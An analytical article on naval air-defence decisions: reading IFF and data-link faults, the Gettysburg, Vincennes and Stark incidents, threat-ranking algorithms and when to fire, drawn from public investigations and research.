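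An aircraft can appear as "unknown" because it did not reply to the IFF query, because the ship's equipment did not receive the reply, or because the software never attached the reply to the track. The label is evidence about the aircraft only in the first case. Suppose that a working IFF system obtains and displays replies from 98% of friendly aircraft, and that hostile aircraft never reply. A missing reply is then 50 times as likely from a hostile aircraft as from a friendly one. If faults in the ship's equipment cut the 98% to 50%, it is only twice as likely. The screen looks the same in both cases, so an operator who does not know about the faults will give the missing reply far too much weight.

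When a data link fails, tracks that came only over the link freeze, drift or disappear, and friendly aircraft stop reporting themselves. An area that nobody is watching can then look empty. The picture may not recover as soon as the link does, because labels that operators assigned during the outage can remain.

### One report counted as two

When the software or the crew counts one report twice, the display shows agreement, which people normally find reassuring. This can happen when a second ship receives a track by data link and passes it on as its own. It can also happen without a software fault, if the operator of a radar aircraft reads out over the radio a track that the aircraft has already sent by data link.

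Bayes' rule gives the size of the error from counting a repeated report as new evidence. The rule multiplies the odds before a report by the strength of the report. Suppose that one in 100 tracks of a certain kind is hostile, so the odds are 1 to 99. A report that is ten times as likely for a hostile track as for any other changes the odds to 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%. A second report of the same strength from an independent source raises the odds to 100 to 99, or about 50%. If the second report only repeats the first, the probability is still 9%, but someone who counts it as independent will reach 50%, and someone who also counts a third copy will reach 91%.

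Operators often won't know whether a report is a copy. In that case, the right probability is usually lower than the midpoint between the answers for a copy and an independent report, which here is about 30%. Suppose that each source calls 80% of hostile tracks hostile and 8% of other tracks hostile, which gives the same strength of ten to one, and that the second report has an even chance of being a copy. If the track is hostile, the second report will agree with the first 90% of the time. If it is not, they will still agree 54% of the time, mostly because copies repeat the first mistake. The agreement therefore favours hostile by only 90 to 54, and the probability rises from 9% to about 14%.

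Two reports on the same aircraft are independent if an error in one does not make an error in the other more likely. Separate equipment doesn't guarantee this. For example, two ships may each query a friendly aircraft and get no reply because of the same fault, a broken transponder on the aircraft.

### The Gettysburg shootdown

Late on 21 December 2024, UTC, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18 Super Hornets over the Red Sea and shot one down. Many accounts give the local date, 22 December. The Navy released its investigation a year later, and according to Breaking Defense it was the most heavily redacted of the four reports published that day. The investigators put the arrival of the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman's strike group in the Red Sea on 14 December, a week before the shootdown. Fabey's *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment* gives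 the same interval, but Air Force Times has the carrier arriving ten days before the shootdown. All times below are in UTC.

The Gettysburg was in charge of the group's air defence but had sailed with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. According to Business Insider, the Navy had found early in the deployment "significant degradation" in the system that let the ship work with other units, including in tracking and identification. *Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026), an analysis of the redacted report, notes that the watch officer's log for the last week showed an average of 11 Mode 5 IFF failures a day, when there should have been none. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigators' list of symptoms, which included stale IFF returns, Mode 5 returns that did not appear on the display, and IFF data that did not correlate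 with CEC.

On the evening of the 21st, the carrier launched its first strike against Houthi positions in Yemen. The Gettysburg reported losing Link 16 at 18:15, two minutes before the strike aircraft took off, and Air Force Times reports that the link returned just after 21:00. The Houthis responded sooner than the crew expected, and the carrier group spent several hours fighting off cruise missiles and drones. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to air defence, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain. The last strike aircraft had landed by 21:51, but some defensive fighters, the jets that refuelled them and an E-2D radar aircraft were still in the air.

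In the five hours before the shootdown, the IFF system failed and needed a reset five times. Nobody reported this up the chain, although the strike group's standing orders required fully working IFF. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a new watch took over in the CIC as the jets were returning and did not know about the malfunction. The new operators also believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. The crew had little to check that belief against because they had only a couple of printed slides from the strike briefing, and the slides left out the plan for the defensive fighters.

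The crew had also reduced the coverage of the Gettysburg's main radar because the ship's helicopter was coming in to land, and they restored it only shortly before the engagements. This left the ship with less of its own tracking history to judge the jets by. The E-2D could provide less help because it was having trouble with its own radar.

At 23:23 the Gettysburg detected two incoming tracks, which the display showed as unknown. The crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles, but they were two jets flying five miles apart. The lead jet was flying at 300 knots, had descended to 2,000 feet and had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. At 23:24 the crew announced over the radio that they were engaging, and fired an SM-2 missile at it. About 40 seconds later they fired a second SM-2 at the other jet. The two aviators in the lead jet ejected just before the missile hit.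 The crew of the second jet lit their afterburners, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them.

At 23:25 the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on what people had been calling a cruise missile, and somebody said "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit. The battle watch captain, who was monitoring the fight for the admiral, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. Under the group's system of "command by negation", a subordinate acts unless a superior objects, so the Gettysburg was free to continue. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that the investigators concluded the admiral should have stopped the second shot. The two shots were only 40 seconds apart, so stopping the second would have required someone to recognise the mistake almost at once. The watch captain's longer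 delay mainly endangered a third Super Hornet, which the Gettysburg had also targeted but did not fire on.

### Technical faults and human faults

The IFF system and Link 16 both failed intermittently. The investigators also listed a problem with the messages friendly aircraft use to report their positions over the link. The ship's IFF trouble was partly due to a software fault, which Navy officers told TWZ they later found "across the board" and not just on cruisers. If IFF had been working properly, the jets would probably have appeared as friendly, and the crew would have had no reason to fire. The reduced radar coverage was a normal precaution for the helicopter, and its effect on the picture was predictable.

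The human faults began well before the tracks appeared. The people who reset the IFF system did not report the failures, and the next watch took over without knowing about them. Investigators described the crew's assumption that IFF and Link 16 were working as "expectation and false belief," according to Air Force Times. In the public accounts, the display correctly showed the jets as unknown, and the crew concluded that they were missiles. They treated the missing friendly label as strong evidence of a threat, even though the equipment faults meant that friendly aircraft could also appear without one.

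The investigators found that sailors across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown but did not speak up firmly enough, which they called a failure of "forceful backup". They also mentioned physical and psychological factors that may have weakened the watch's understanding, and Business Insider reports that fatigue may have been one of them.

The Navy's summary, in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), cites too little joint training, weak backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion across the group, but does not mention the equipment. The summary is therefore a misleading basis for deciding how far crews should trust their systems, because the investigators counted the condition of the IFF and Link 16 among the circumstances of the shootdown. Shukla gives more weight to the equipment and argues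 that the group should have tightened its procedures once problems with IFF and data links were known.

An earlier account, Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, goes further. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, wrote there that the ship's software was holding up IFF replies, position reports from friendly aircraft and electronic-warfare reports. He also wrote that one operator had recognised the jet from its radar emissions, but reported it by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report got stuck. If so, a single program held up reports from several apparently separate sources. But Eyer was writing months before the investigation came out and relied on unnamed sources, and the public accounts of the investigation do not confirm these details.

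Comparable cases at sea are rare or poorly documented. Business Insider mentions that a German warship mistakenly targeted an American MQ-9 drone in the Red Sea area in February 2024, and that the missiles missed because of a fault in the ship's radar system. The article gives too little detail to show whether the sensors, the identification or the crew caused the mistake. Shukla compares the Gettysburg case with a better-documented one on land. In March 2003 a US Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew, after classifying it as a missile aimed at the battery's radar. The American investigators thought the Tornado's IFF was probably not working. The British board added that the battery lacked the communications to see the wider air picture.

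### The software repairs

Navy officers told TWZ that the service had spent more than $55 million since the shootdown fixing faults in Aegis, including the IFF problem, and had changed how it trains crews. In April 2026 the admiral in charge of the Navy's combat systems said that operations against Iran had helped his office get fixes to deployed ships faster. Taylor (2026), in *War on Iran gives U.S. Navy real-time view of combat system performance*, reports that automated testing now helps the office decide whether an update is ready to send.

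Independent testing gives reasons for caution. In March 2025 the Navy tested Aegis on the Chosin, a cruiser of the same class as the Gettysburg. DOT&E's *Aegis Modernization Program* reports that problems appeared in both Aegis and CEC when the Chosin and a destroyer tracked targets together over CEC. It also reports continuing concerns about the reliability of the Aegis displays and the SPY-1 radar. The testers did not yet have enough data to judge how effective this generation of Aegis is, and the Navy expects to finish testing it in fiscal year 2027. These findings don't show that the IFF repair failed, but a crew with the new software should watch whether friendly aircraft keep their labels before relying on the software as much as its designers intended.

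### Checking a track, in order

Sensor health is the first thing to check because it affects how to read everything else on the screen. Operators can do most of this check before a suspicious track appears. At every handover, the outgoing watch should report which sensors and links have failed in the last few hours, even if they are working now, and which parts of the sky the radar is not covering. Operators can also run a quick test using a friendly aircraft whose position they know. If the ship's own helicopter also shows as unknown, the fault is probably on the ship. A correct label is less conclusive because an intermittent fault can come back a minute later.

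The next check is the age of the data, counted from the last real measurement, which may be much older than the symbol's last movement. The identity may be older than the position, especially if the track has crossed another one or the link has been down. Operators should also check when the track began. If it appeared just as the radar returned to full coverage, its sudden appearance is not good evidence of a missile launch.

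After that, the operator should trace each report to its origin and count the origins. A voice report and a data-link report from the same radar aircraft are one source. If nobody can say where a second report came from, it should add very little confidence. A source of a different kind is worth more. The Gettysburg's crew could have asked the carrier which aircraft had not yet landed, and the answer would not have depended on the cruiser's IFF, Link 16 or radar.

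The last check is for missing evidence. A friendly aircraft should answer IFF and report itself over the link, so silence is evidence that a track is not friendly, though how strong depends on the state of the equipment. Likewise, the crew might expect a missile to come with a launch report, homing radar emissions, or a missile's speed and height. If their sensors should have picked these up and did not, that is evidence against a missile. Whoever passes the track to the TAO should include the gaps, for instance "unknown, IFF reset ten minutes ago, 300 knots and descending towards the carrier". Reporting only "unknown" would leave out most of what the TAO needs to know, unless the display also shows the quality of the data.

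## Checking a threat ranking

A threat ranking can be wrong even when every track in it is accurate, because the software infers intent from indirect clues. An officer checking the ranking needs to know which clues the software uses and how much weight it gives each. US Navy researchers have described one experimental threat-rating algorithm in some detail.

### A rating modelled on officers' judgement

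*Air Threat Assessment* (Liebhaber and Feher, 2002) combined several studies of how US Navy personnel rate aircraft and turned the results into an algorithm. The participants averaged three and a half years at sea in air-defence jobs on Aegis ships. Together they used 18 cues, though each participant typically used only 6 to 13 for any one aircraft. The researchers weighted each cue by how often and how early participants used it. The six critical cues, in order of importance, were the aircraft's origin, its IFF reply, intelligence reports, its altitude, how close it was to a civil air lane, and its radar emissions.

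The algorithm copies the routine that the participants seemed to follow:

1. It starts from a template for the expected type of aircraft, such as an airliner. The template lists the relevant cues, the normal range for each, and a baseline threat rating on a scale from 1 to 7.
2. It reads the six critical cues. Each value can move the rating up or down, by an amount that reflects how threatening experienced personnel considered that value.
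3. It keeps a separate score for how well the track fits the template. A value outside the normal range lowers the fit by the weight of that cue.
4. If all six values are normal, it stops. Otherwise it goes on to the template's remaining cues, where normal values restore some of the fit and abnormal ones lower it further. It stops when the fit is back to 100% or the cues run out.

For an aircraft near a coast, Liebhaber and Feher report that a speed of 250 knots adds 0.2 to the rating and a speed of 500 knots adds 1.8. The other numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the template is for an airliner, with a baseline of 2.0 and a normal altitude of at least 20,000 feet. The aircraft has come from a civil airport, gives a civil IFF reply and is flying in an air lane, and nothing in its emissions or the intelligence reports is unusual. But it is at 10,000 feet, which adds 0.8 and lowers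 the fit to 90%. Because altitude is a critical cue and is abnormal, the algorithm goes on to check speed. The rating is 3.0 at 250 knots and 4.6 at 500 knots. That difference could easily move the aircraft past several others in the list.

If the same aircraft is at 30,000 feet, all six critical cues are normal, so the algorithm stops before it checks speed. The rating stays at 2.0 whether the aircraft is flying at 250 knots or 500. An officer can't assume that a low rating from this kind of software is based on everything on the screen.

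### Agreement with experts

Liebhaber and Feher compared the algorithm's ratings with those of 17 experienced officers and sailors and found a correlation of r = .708, which means the algorithm's ratings accounted for about half of the variation in the human ones (r² ≈ 0.5). The algorithm's ratings also fell within the range of disagreement among the officers and sailors.

The test probably covered only about ten tracks, because a correlation of .708 across ten pairs of ratings gives the reported p-value of .022. With so few tracks, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.93.

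Even a perfect correlation would not show that the ratings were accurate, because the experts' opinions were the standard and the algorithm's adjustments came from people with the same training and experience. Suppose everyone in this community believes airliners always fly down the centre of an air lane, when many drift a few miles off it. The experts would rate the threat from those airliners too high, the algorithm would reproduce their error, and the correlation would go up. Testing accuracy would require tracks whose true identity and intent were known, including attackers that tried to look harmless. Liebhaber and Feher do report that the algorithm rated enemy tracks higher than friendly ones, which is some evidence that it can tell them apart in the researchers' scenarios.

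Officers will probably accept a threat ranking easily if it resembles their own, but a system that makes the same mistakes as its operators is a poor check on their judgment.

### Explaining conflicting data away

The participants kept a template when the data conflicted with it. In about 36% of the cases with unexpected data, they explained the data in a way that fit the type of aircraft they already had in mind. Sometimes they attributed the data to another cause. For example, an officer might say that an airliner is flying low because it has just taken off. Sometimes they inferred an intention, such as a military aircraft descending for a closer look at the ship.

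Such reasons are often correct, since most odd readings have ordinary causes. But they can also let an operator keep a wrong first guess about the type of aircraft despite almost any conflicting data. Liebhaber and Feher did not study how people arrive at that guess, and their published procedure does not make the algorithm try a second template when the first fits badly. They also found that an unexpected value for one critical cue could change a threat rating, whatever the overall pattern of the data. A single false IFF reply could therefore seriously distort the rating.

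### Bayesian and learned rankings

A Bayesian method replaces the hand-set adjustments with probabilities and combines them by Bayes' rule, as in the earlier example of repeated reports. In *A Bayesian network approach to threat evaluation*, Johansson and Falkman (2008) built an air-defence system this way because it can handle imperfect observations. For example, if the radar has not measured an aircraft's height, the calculation can leave height out.

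However, as *Modeling Intelligent Decision Making Command And Control Agents* (2019) points out, methods like this need prior probabilities, such as the probability that an aircraft is hostile before considering any evidence about it. Suppose the combined evidence on a track is 20 times as likely from a hostile aircraft as from a harmless one. If one aircraft in 1,000 is hostile, this one has about a 2% chance of being hostile, but if one in ten is, the chance is about 69%. Somebody has to choose the prior, and one that suits a war at sea will make ordinary airliners look dangerous in a busy strait. An officer should be able to find out the current prior and who last changed it.

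*An Application of Evidential Networks to Threat Assessment* (Benavoli, Ristic and colleagues) uses a related method to estimate threat from evidence about intent and capability. Evidential methods can leave some belief uncommitted, so ignorance need not be treated as a 50-50 chance. Australia's DST Group, a defence research organisation, tried the algorithm on naval warfare and concluded that the software needed further development, including a proper user interface.

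In *Eval-PPO* (2025), a neural network that ranked enemies in a computer game became much less accurate when it faced more enemies than it had in training. It trained with at most three enemies present at once and was then tested with four, five and six. Averaged over five training runs, its accuracy was 65% with four enemies, 36% with five and 16% with six. It still generally beat the rule-based method in the same test. If a correct answer meant getting the whole order right, some of the drop in accuracy was unavoidable, because there are 24 ways to order four enemies and 720 ways to order six. Still, a crew facing a larger raid than any in the training data should not expect the usual accuracy.

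An accuracy figure also depends on what counts as the right answer. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) reports 93% accuracy in predicting intent. Under its rules, an aircraft is hostile if it behaves as if attacking and belongs to one of the more dangerous types, such as a multi-role fighter or a military helicopter. A fighter pilot who flew at a ship only to provoke its crew would probably count as hostile. If the test used the same rules to decide the right answers, the 93% measures how well the software matches this definition rather than the pilot's actual intent.

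### What a rank means

A threat ranking always puts some track first, even if the only tracks are 20 airliners. If a missile then appears, the top airliner drops to second, though nothing about it has changed.

Most rankings reflect how much harm a track could do and how soon, as well as how likely it is to be hostile, so a rank is not a probability of hostility. Suppose one track has a 5% chance of being hostile and could hit the ship within a minute, while another is certainly hostile but 40 minutes away. A sensible ranking would put the first track at the top because it needs attention now, and an officer who took first place to mean "almost certainly hostile" would be badly wrong. The ratings behind the ranks are not probabilities either. To learn what share of aircraft rated 6 on Liebhaber and Feher's scale attack, someone would have to check the ratings against outcomes.

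*A Novel Two-Stage Dynamic Decision Support based Optimal Threat Evaluation* (2009) treats the ranking as the order in which to neutralise threats. That makes sense in a missile raid, where everything on the list is an attacker. In mixed traffic, the officer first has to decide whether the top track is a threat at all. The ranking can't establish that, so it works better as the order in which to examine tracks.

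### The Vincennes, July 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) could compare the crew's reports with the computer records on the ship's data tapes. Its published findings mention no computed threat rating for the airliner, and the crew weighed the cues themselves.

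The Airbus took off at 06:47 UTC, 27 minutes late, from an airfield that Iranian military aircraft also used. The ship's radar detected it at 47 nautical miles, and an operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy". At about 06:50 the identification supervisor reported a military IFF reply that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and another operator tagged the track as an F-14 on the large screen. A minute later an officer stood up and said it might be a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised his hand to acknowledge this. The captain had told his superiors that he meant to fire at 20 miles, but he waited. The ship fired two missiles at 06:54, when the aircraft was 10 miles away.

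| | Ship's recordings | Crew's reports and recollections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, 12,950 feet at launch | Descending, with several people recalling about 7,800 feet |
| IFF replies | Mode III, code 6760 only | Mode II, code 1100, and Mode III, code 6675 |
| Speed | 385 knots at launch | About 445 knots |
| Identity | No automatic identification of aircraft type | F-14 |

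Civil and military aircraft both use Mode III, but only military aircraft use Mode II. The investigators traced the Mode II report to a separate IFF panel. This panel read replies from a zone at a set range, and the operator had to move the zone by hand to follow an aircraft. The supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, while the zone stayed over the airfield. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far that day, so the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground rather than the airliner.

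The altitude reports were correct until the airliner was about 15 miles away. After that, the tactical information coordinator, an operator who passed track data to the command team, reported that the airliner was descending. The large screens could not show live altitude, so anyone checking it had to read a small readout on a console. The officer advising the captain on air defence had one directly in front of him but passed the report on without checking it. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people".

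Liebhaber and Feher's six critical cues show how the aircraft could stay labelled an F-14. The airfield was both civil and military, and intelligence had warned of attacks over the holiday weekend. The aircraft was inside its 20-mile-wide air lane, but 3.4 miles from the centreline, and the captain had seen other airliners keep to the middle. No fighter radar was detectable, but F-14s could fly with their radars off. Iranian military aircraft had also used civil IFF codes and followed civil air lanes. Each of these explanations was reasonable, but together they meant that almost nothing an airliner normally does could count as evidence that this was one. The identification therefore depended heavily on altitude and the false IFF reply.

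The crew may also have underestimated how common airliners were because of their recent experience. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the area had issued 150 challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. Yet at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through one regional control centre in a single week that July. Many of the aircraft over the Gulf were airliners, even though those that warships decided to challenge were usually military.

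### Why the crew reported a descent

The investigators thought that stress had led the coordinator to unconsciously distort the data to fit an expected attack, a process they called "scenario fulfillment". They also suggested that he might simply have misread the display, or that others might have mistaken his range figures for altitudes. One recalled altitude, 7,800 feet, matched the airliner's real altitude 33 seconds after the first missile hit, when the airliner was falling towards the sea. Some of the crew's memories of a descent may therefore be of what happened after the launch.

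Roberts (1992), in *Reconstructing Combat Decisions*, quotes a medical team that visited the ship and thought it "highly implausible" that five or more people had misperceived the data in the same way. Dotterway (1992), in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, offers a different explanation, which the ship's captain, Will Rogers, also supported. The airliner's track number changed from 4474 to 4131 early in its flight, and Dotterway argues that the crew confused the airliner with a second aircraft. Roberts identifies the second aircraft as an American A-6 that was descending far away.

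The official timeline gives this some support. At about 06:52 an operator called up track 4474 and got an aircraft 110 miles away, flying at 448 knots, which is much closer than the airliner's speed to the one the crew remembered. Hutchins and Kowalski (1993), in *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, saw similar mix-ups when they ran ten teams through exercises in a simulated Aegis operations room. In one scenario, people repeatedly gave a neutral aircraft's track number when they meant a hostile one.

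A track-number mix-up may explain some of the reports, but it is less likely to explain all of them. The second aircraft was at 11,900 feet when the operator called it up, and the system dropped its track 40 seconds later, apparently before the coordinator first reported a descent. The investigators also found no sign that the data link had given two aircraft the number 4131. Captain Rogers stood to benefit from an explanation that cleared his crew, and the Navy from one that cleared Aegis. The recordings can't settle the question because they don't show what the captain and his two senior advisers had called up on their displays.

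### Too much trust in Aegis, or too little?

Some people conclude from the Vincennes incident that its crew trusted a powerful machine too much, and others that the crew rejected the machine's correct data. Time's *blaming men not machines* reported that Navy leaders had feared the investigation would discredit Aegis, until leaked findings blamed its operators.

The recordings are hard to reconcile with the first reading. Aegis had the correct altitude and IFF code, and the investigators concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. People had labeled the aircraft an F-14, and Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft.

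Some trust in equipment was misplaced, though. The identification supervisor accepted a reply from the IFF panel without checking where it came from. Once an operator had typed "F-14" on the large screen, the label probably looked more authoritative than a spoken guess. The admiral, who was on another ship, approved the engagement partly because he had confidence in Aegis, according to the investigators. He had no usable live data link to check the report himself.

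On the second reading, people saw the correct data and rejected it. The coordinator may have done so, since his own readout should have shown the aircraft climbing, but there is little evidence that the others did. The air-defence adviser did not look at the data. The captain was busy with the gunboats and normally left the readouts to operators who he thought could read them better. Both trusted their shipmates' reports, so they never got as far as rejecting the data. Training the crew to trust Aegis more, or to trust it less, would not have fixed this unless it also made someone check the altitude.

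It is uncertain whether a correct altitude report would have saved the airliner. Crowe doubted that the altitude alone was decisive, since the aircraft was still approaching, unidentified and not answering warnings. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the last report of a descent might have been pivotal. The captain of the frigate Sides, about 18 miles away, judged the same aircraft harmless based on its course relative to his ship, its lack of radar emissions, past flights, and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. His decision was easier because the aircraft was not heading for him, but it shows that the available cues could support a different judgement.

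### The Stark, May 1987

The opposite error had happened less than 14 months earlier. On the evening of 17 May 1987, the frigate Stark was patrolling the Persian Gulf when it received a report of an Iraqi F-1 fighter from an American radar aircraft. The ship's captain did not regard the fighter as a threat and did not engage it. The fighter's pilot fired two missiles, which both hit the ship and killed 37 sailors. The US government treated the attack as a mistake by Iraq.

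The Stark's crew knew about the aircraft, so the failure was not simply one of detection. An Iraqi fighter had an obvious reason to be over the Gulf that did not involve the Stark. Iraq was at war with Iran, not the United States, and by Dotterway's figures it carried out 153 of the 248 attacks on shipping between March 1984 and June 1987. An officer could have taken everything the pilot did before firing as preparation for attacking a tanker. A threat ranking that gave a lot of weight to the aircraft's nationality might have been wrong for the same reason.

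After the attack on the Stark, the US Navy gave its captains clearer authority to act on signs of hostile intent and told them they did not have to wait to be shot at. Department of Defense investigators listed the Stark among the reasons the Vincennes captain decided to fire. A lower threshold for treating an aircraft as hostile would have helped the Stark, but it increased the danger to Flight 655. Adjusting the threshold in a threat ranking likewise trades missed attacks against false alarms, and only better evidence can reduce both.

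### Questions to ask about the top track

The captain of the Vincennes had about three minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of the aircraft and deciding to fire, and most of his attention was on the gunboats. A crew can learn beforehand how its system weights the cues and what prior it uses. The questions that remain during an engagement have to be short, and the captain can assign them to someone who is not directing another fight.

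- Are we all talking about the same aircraft? Give its bearing and range as well as its track number.
- What type of aircraft are we assuming it is, and where did that come from? A type that an operator entered after one IFF reply is only as good as that reply.
- Which cue is raising the rating most, and who can see it on a console now? If the answer is "descending", somebody should read out two altitudes a few seconds apart.
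- Would the track still be near the top without that cue? If not, check that cue before any other.
- What have we explained away? Someone should say the list aloud, for example "civil code, inside the air lane, no radar", and then ask how an airliner would look any different.
- Is it first because it looks hostile, or because it is close and there is little time? In the second case, the rank is a reason to hurry the identification and says little about the answer.
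- Which track lower down could hurt us most if we are wrong about it? On the Stark, this was the question that mattered.

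## Accepting, refusing or delaying a proposed engagement

An officer who receives an engagement proposal can accept it, refuse it, or wait for more evidence. The decision depends only partly on how much the officer trusts the system. Two officers may agree that a track is 40% likely to be hostile and rightly make different decisions if one is defending a carrier in wartime and the other is crossing a busy strait in peacetime. The system may also optimize for a different goal from the captain's.

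### How the software picks a weapon

Weapon assignment is a standard problem in operations research, the mathematics of allocating resources. Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026), in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, give the basic version. Each threat j has a value Vⱼ, which is higher the more it matters to destroy it. Weapon i has a probability pᵢⱼ of destroying threat j, and xᵢⱼ is 1 if the software assigns that weapon to that threat and 0 if not. The software looks for the assignments that make this sum as small as possible:

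Σⱼ Vⱼ Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼxᵢⱼ)

The product is the chance that a threat survives everything the ship fires at it, so the sum is the expected value of the surviving threats.

Suppose threat A has a value of 10, threat B has a value of 4, and the ship has three missiles, each with a 70% chance of destroying its target. Firing two missiles at A and one at B leaves an expected threat value of 10 × 0.09 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.1. Firing one at A and two at B leaves 3.36, and firing all three at A leaves 4.27. The software proposes the first option because it leaves the lowest value.

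The search gets much harder as the numbers of weapons and targets grow. Pytlak and colleagues say that the basic version takes at least several tens of minutes to solve for 200 weapons and 200 targets, though newer methods can handle more than 10,000. A single ship usually faces far fewer threats than that, so a strange proposal is more likely to come from bad inputs than from errors in the computation. The values depend on a threat evaluation that may be wrong, and the kill probabilities may come from tests in easier conditions. The formula also treats misses as independent. If two missiles fly towards the same badly placed track, the chance that both miss could be close to 30% instead of the 9% the formula gives.

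When there is time, the ship can fire one missile, see whether it hits, and fire another only if it misses, which is called shoot-look-shoot. Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, shows that the chance of a hit is the same as if the ship fired all the missiles together. With two missiles that each have a 70% chance of hitting, it is 91% either way, but shoot-look-shoot uses 1.3 missiles on average instead of two.

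### What the calculation may leave out

Pytlak and colleagues' version requires every weapon to be assigned to a target, so the ship keeps none for the next raid. Norkin's version lets the ship hold missiles back and can include a penalty for each one fired. In the example above, a fourth missile would be most useful against B, reducing the expected surviving value by 0.84. The software should hold that missile back if the penalty is 1 on the same scale, but will propose firing it if nobody has entered a penalty. Norkin's version also allows a minimum kill probability for particular targets. A captain who wants at least a 95% chance of stopping A needs three of these missiles, because two give only 91%.

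Researchers also disagree about the goal. *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) cites work in which the goal is to destroy as many targets as possible, to protect the defender's assets, or to keep costs down. These goals can produce different proposals for the same raid. A missile that will land in empty sea is worth shooting down under the first goal but not the second.

*Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025), which tries using a large language model to assign interceptors to attackers, notes that classical methods commonly make the assignment first and plan the interceptor's flight path afterwards. The kill probability in a proposal may therefore be out of date if the attacker has since turned.

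A navy can build some of the rules of engagement into the calculation by forbidding certain pairings of weapon and target. It can also forbid lines of fire that cross a friendly aircraft's route. Other limits are harder to enter, such as the chance that debris will fall on a fishing fleet. Officers need to know before the watch which of these limits the software includes, because they have to check the rest themselves.

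The most serious omission from the basic formula is the harm from shooting at something harmless. Another shot can only reduce the total, so if an airliner has wrongly received a value of 10, the software will assign two missiles to it and count its destruction as a success.

### The threshold for firing

A simple calculation puts that harm back in. Let h be the probability that the track is hostile, W the cost of a wrong shot and M the cost of a missed threat. Firing has an expected cost of (1 − h)W, and holding fire has an expected cost of hM. Firing is better when hM is greater than (1 − h)W, which is the same as

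h > W/(W + M)

If M is nine times W, the threshold is 0.1, which might suit a contact flying fast and low towards a carrier in a war zone with no civil flights. If W is nine times M, the threshold is 0.9, which might suit an unidentified aircraft near an air lane in peacetime. A 40% probability that a track is hostile is well above the first threshold and well below the second.

As a rough guide to the stakes, the Vincennes killed 290 people by firing, and 37 sailors died on the Stark, which never engaged its attacker. If these numbers were typical and deaths were the only harm, the threshold for firing would be 290/(290 + 37), or about 0.89. If the missed attack would also have killed 290, the threshold would be 0.5. Nobody knows beforehand which number will apply, and either mistake could have wider consequences, such as starting a war by firing wrongly or losing one by failing to stop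 a missile.

The formula assumes that firing always stops a real attacker. If firing stops an attacker only 70% of the time, it prevents only 70% of M, and the two thresholds rise from 10% and 90% to about 14% and 93%. The value of h must also be a true probability, not a threat rank or a rating out of seven. Passing the test does not authorize firing, because the rules of engagement may still forbid it.

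An officer can refuse a proposal without distrusting the system. The officer may accept its estimate of h completely and still think that a wrong shot would do too much harm. More training on how accurate the identifications are would not and should not change that refusal. The captain can reduce this kind of disagreement by telling the watch beforehand how bad each mistake would be in the current waters.

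### How many seconds are left

Suppose a missile flying five metres above the sea at 300 metres a second appears on radar 30 kilometres away. Because of the curve of the earth, that is about as far as a radar 30 metres above the sea can detect it. If the crew must decide by the time the missile is 10 kilometres away, they have about 67 seconds (20,000/300).

They can't spend all of that time thinking. If the radar sweeps every four seconds and the software needs four contacts to start a track, the track appears 12 seconds after the first contact. If permission to fire passes through three people, at five seconds each, that takes another 15 seconds. About 40 seconds remain to check the track, the ranking and the proposal.

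For a missile travelling at twice the speed of sound, about 680 metres a second, the total time available is 29 seconds. The track and the permission still take 27 seconds, which leaves the crew two seconds.

### When one more check is worth the wait

A check is useful only if its result could change the decision. If the threshold for firing is 10% and the most reassuring answer would only lower the probability from 60% to 20%, the crew will fire anyway and should not spend time asking.

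When a check could change the decision, its benefit is the wrong shots it prevents, and its cost is the extra attackers that get through because the ship fired later. Suppose the officer would otherwise fire now, hostile aircraft never pass the check, and any shot at a harmless aircraft costs the full W. Waiting is then better when

(1 − h) × r × W > h × d × M

where r is the chance that the check clears a harmless aircraft and d is the added chance that a real attacker gets through because of the delay.

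A check such as asking the carrier whether one of its jets is on that bearing might take 20 seconds and clear nine in ten harmless aircraft. An attacker at 300 metres a second covers six kilometres in that time. Suppose that firing at 16 kilometres leaves time for shoot-look-shoot with two missiles, each with a 70% chance of stopping the attacker, but firing at 10 kilometres leaves time for only one. The delay then reduces the chance of stopping a real attacker from 91% to 70%, so d is 0.21.

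| | M is nine times W | W is nine times M |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic threshold for firing | 10% | 90% |
| Wait for the check if the probability of hostility is below | 32% | 97% |

How sure an officer should be that a contact is a threat before firing depends on which mistake would be worse. An officer who is 95% sure should still wait if a wrong shot would be worse, but one who is only 40% sure should fire if missing a threat would be worse and the rules of engagement allow it.

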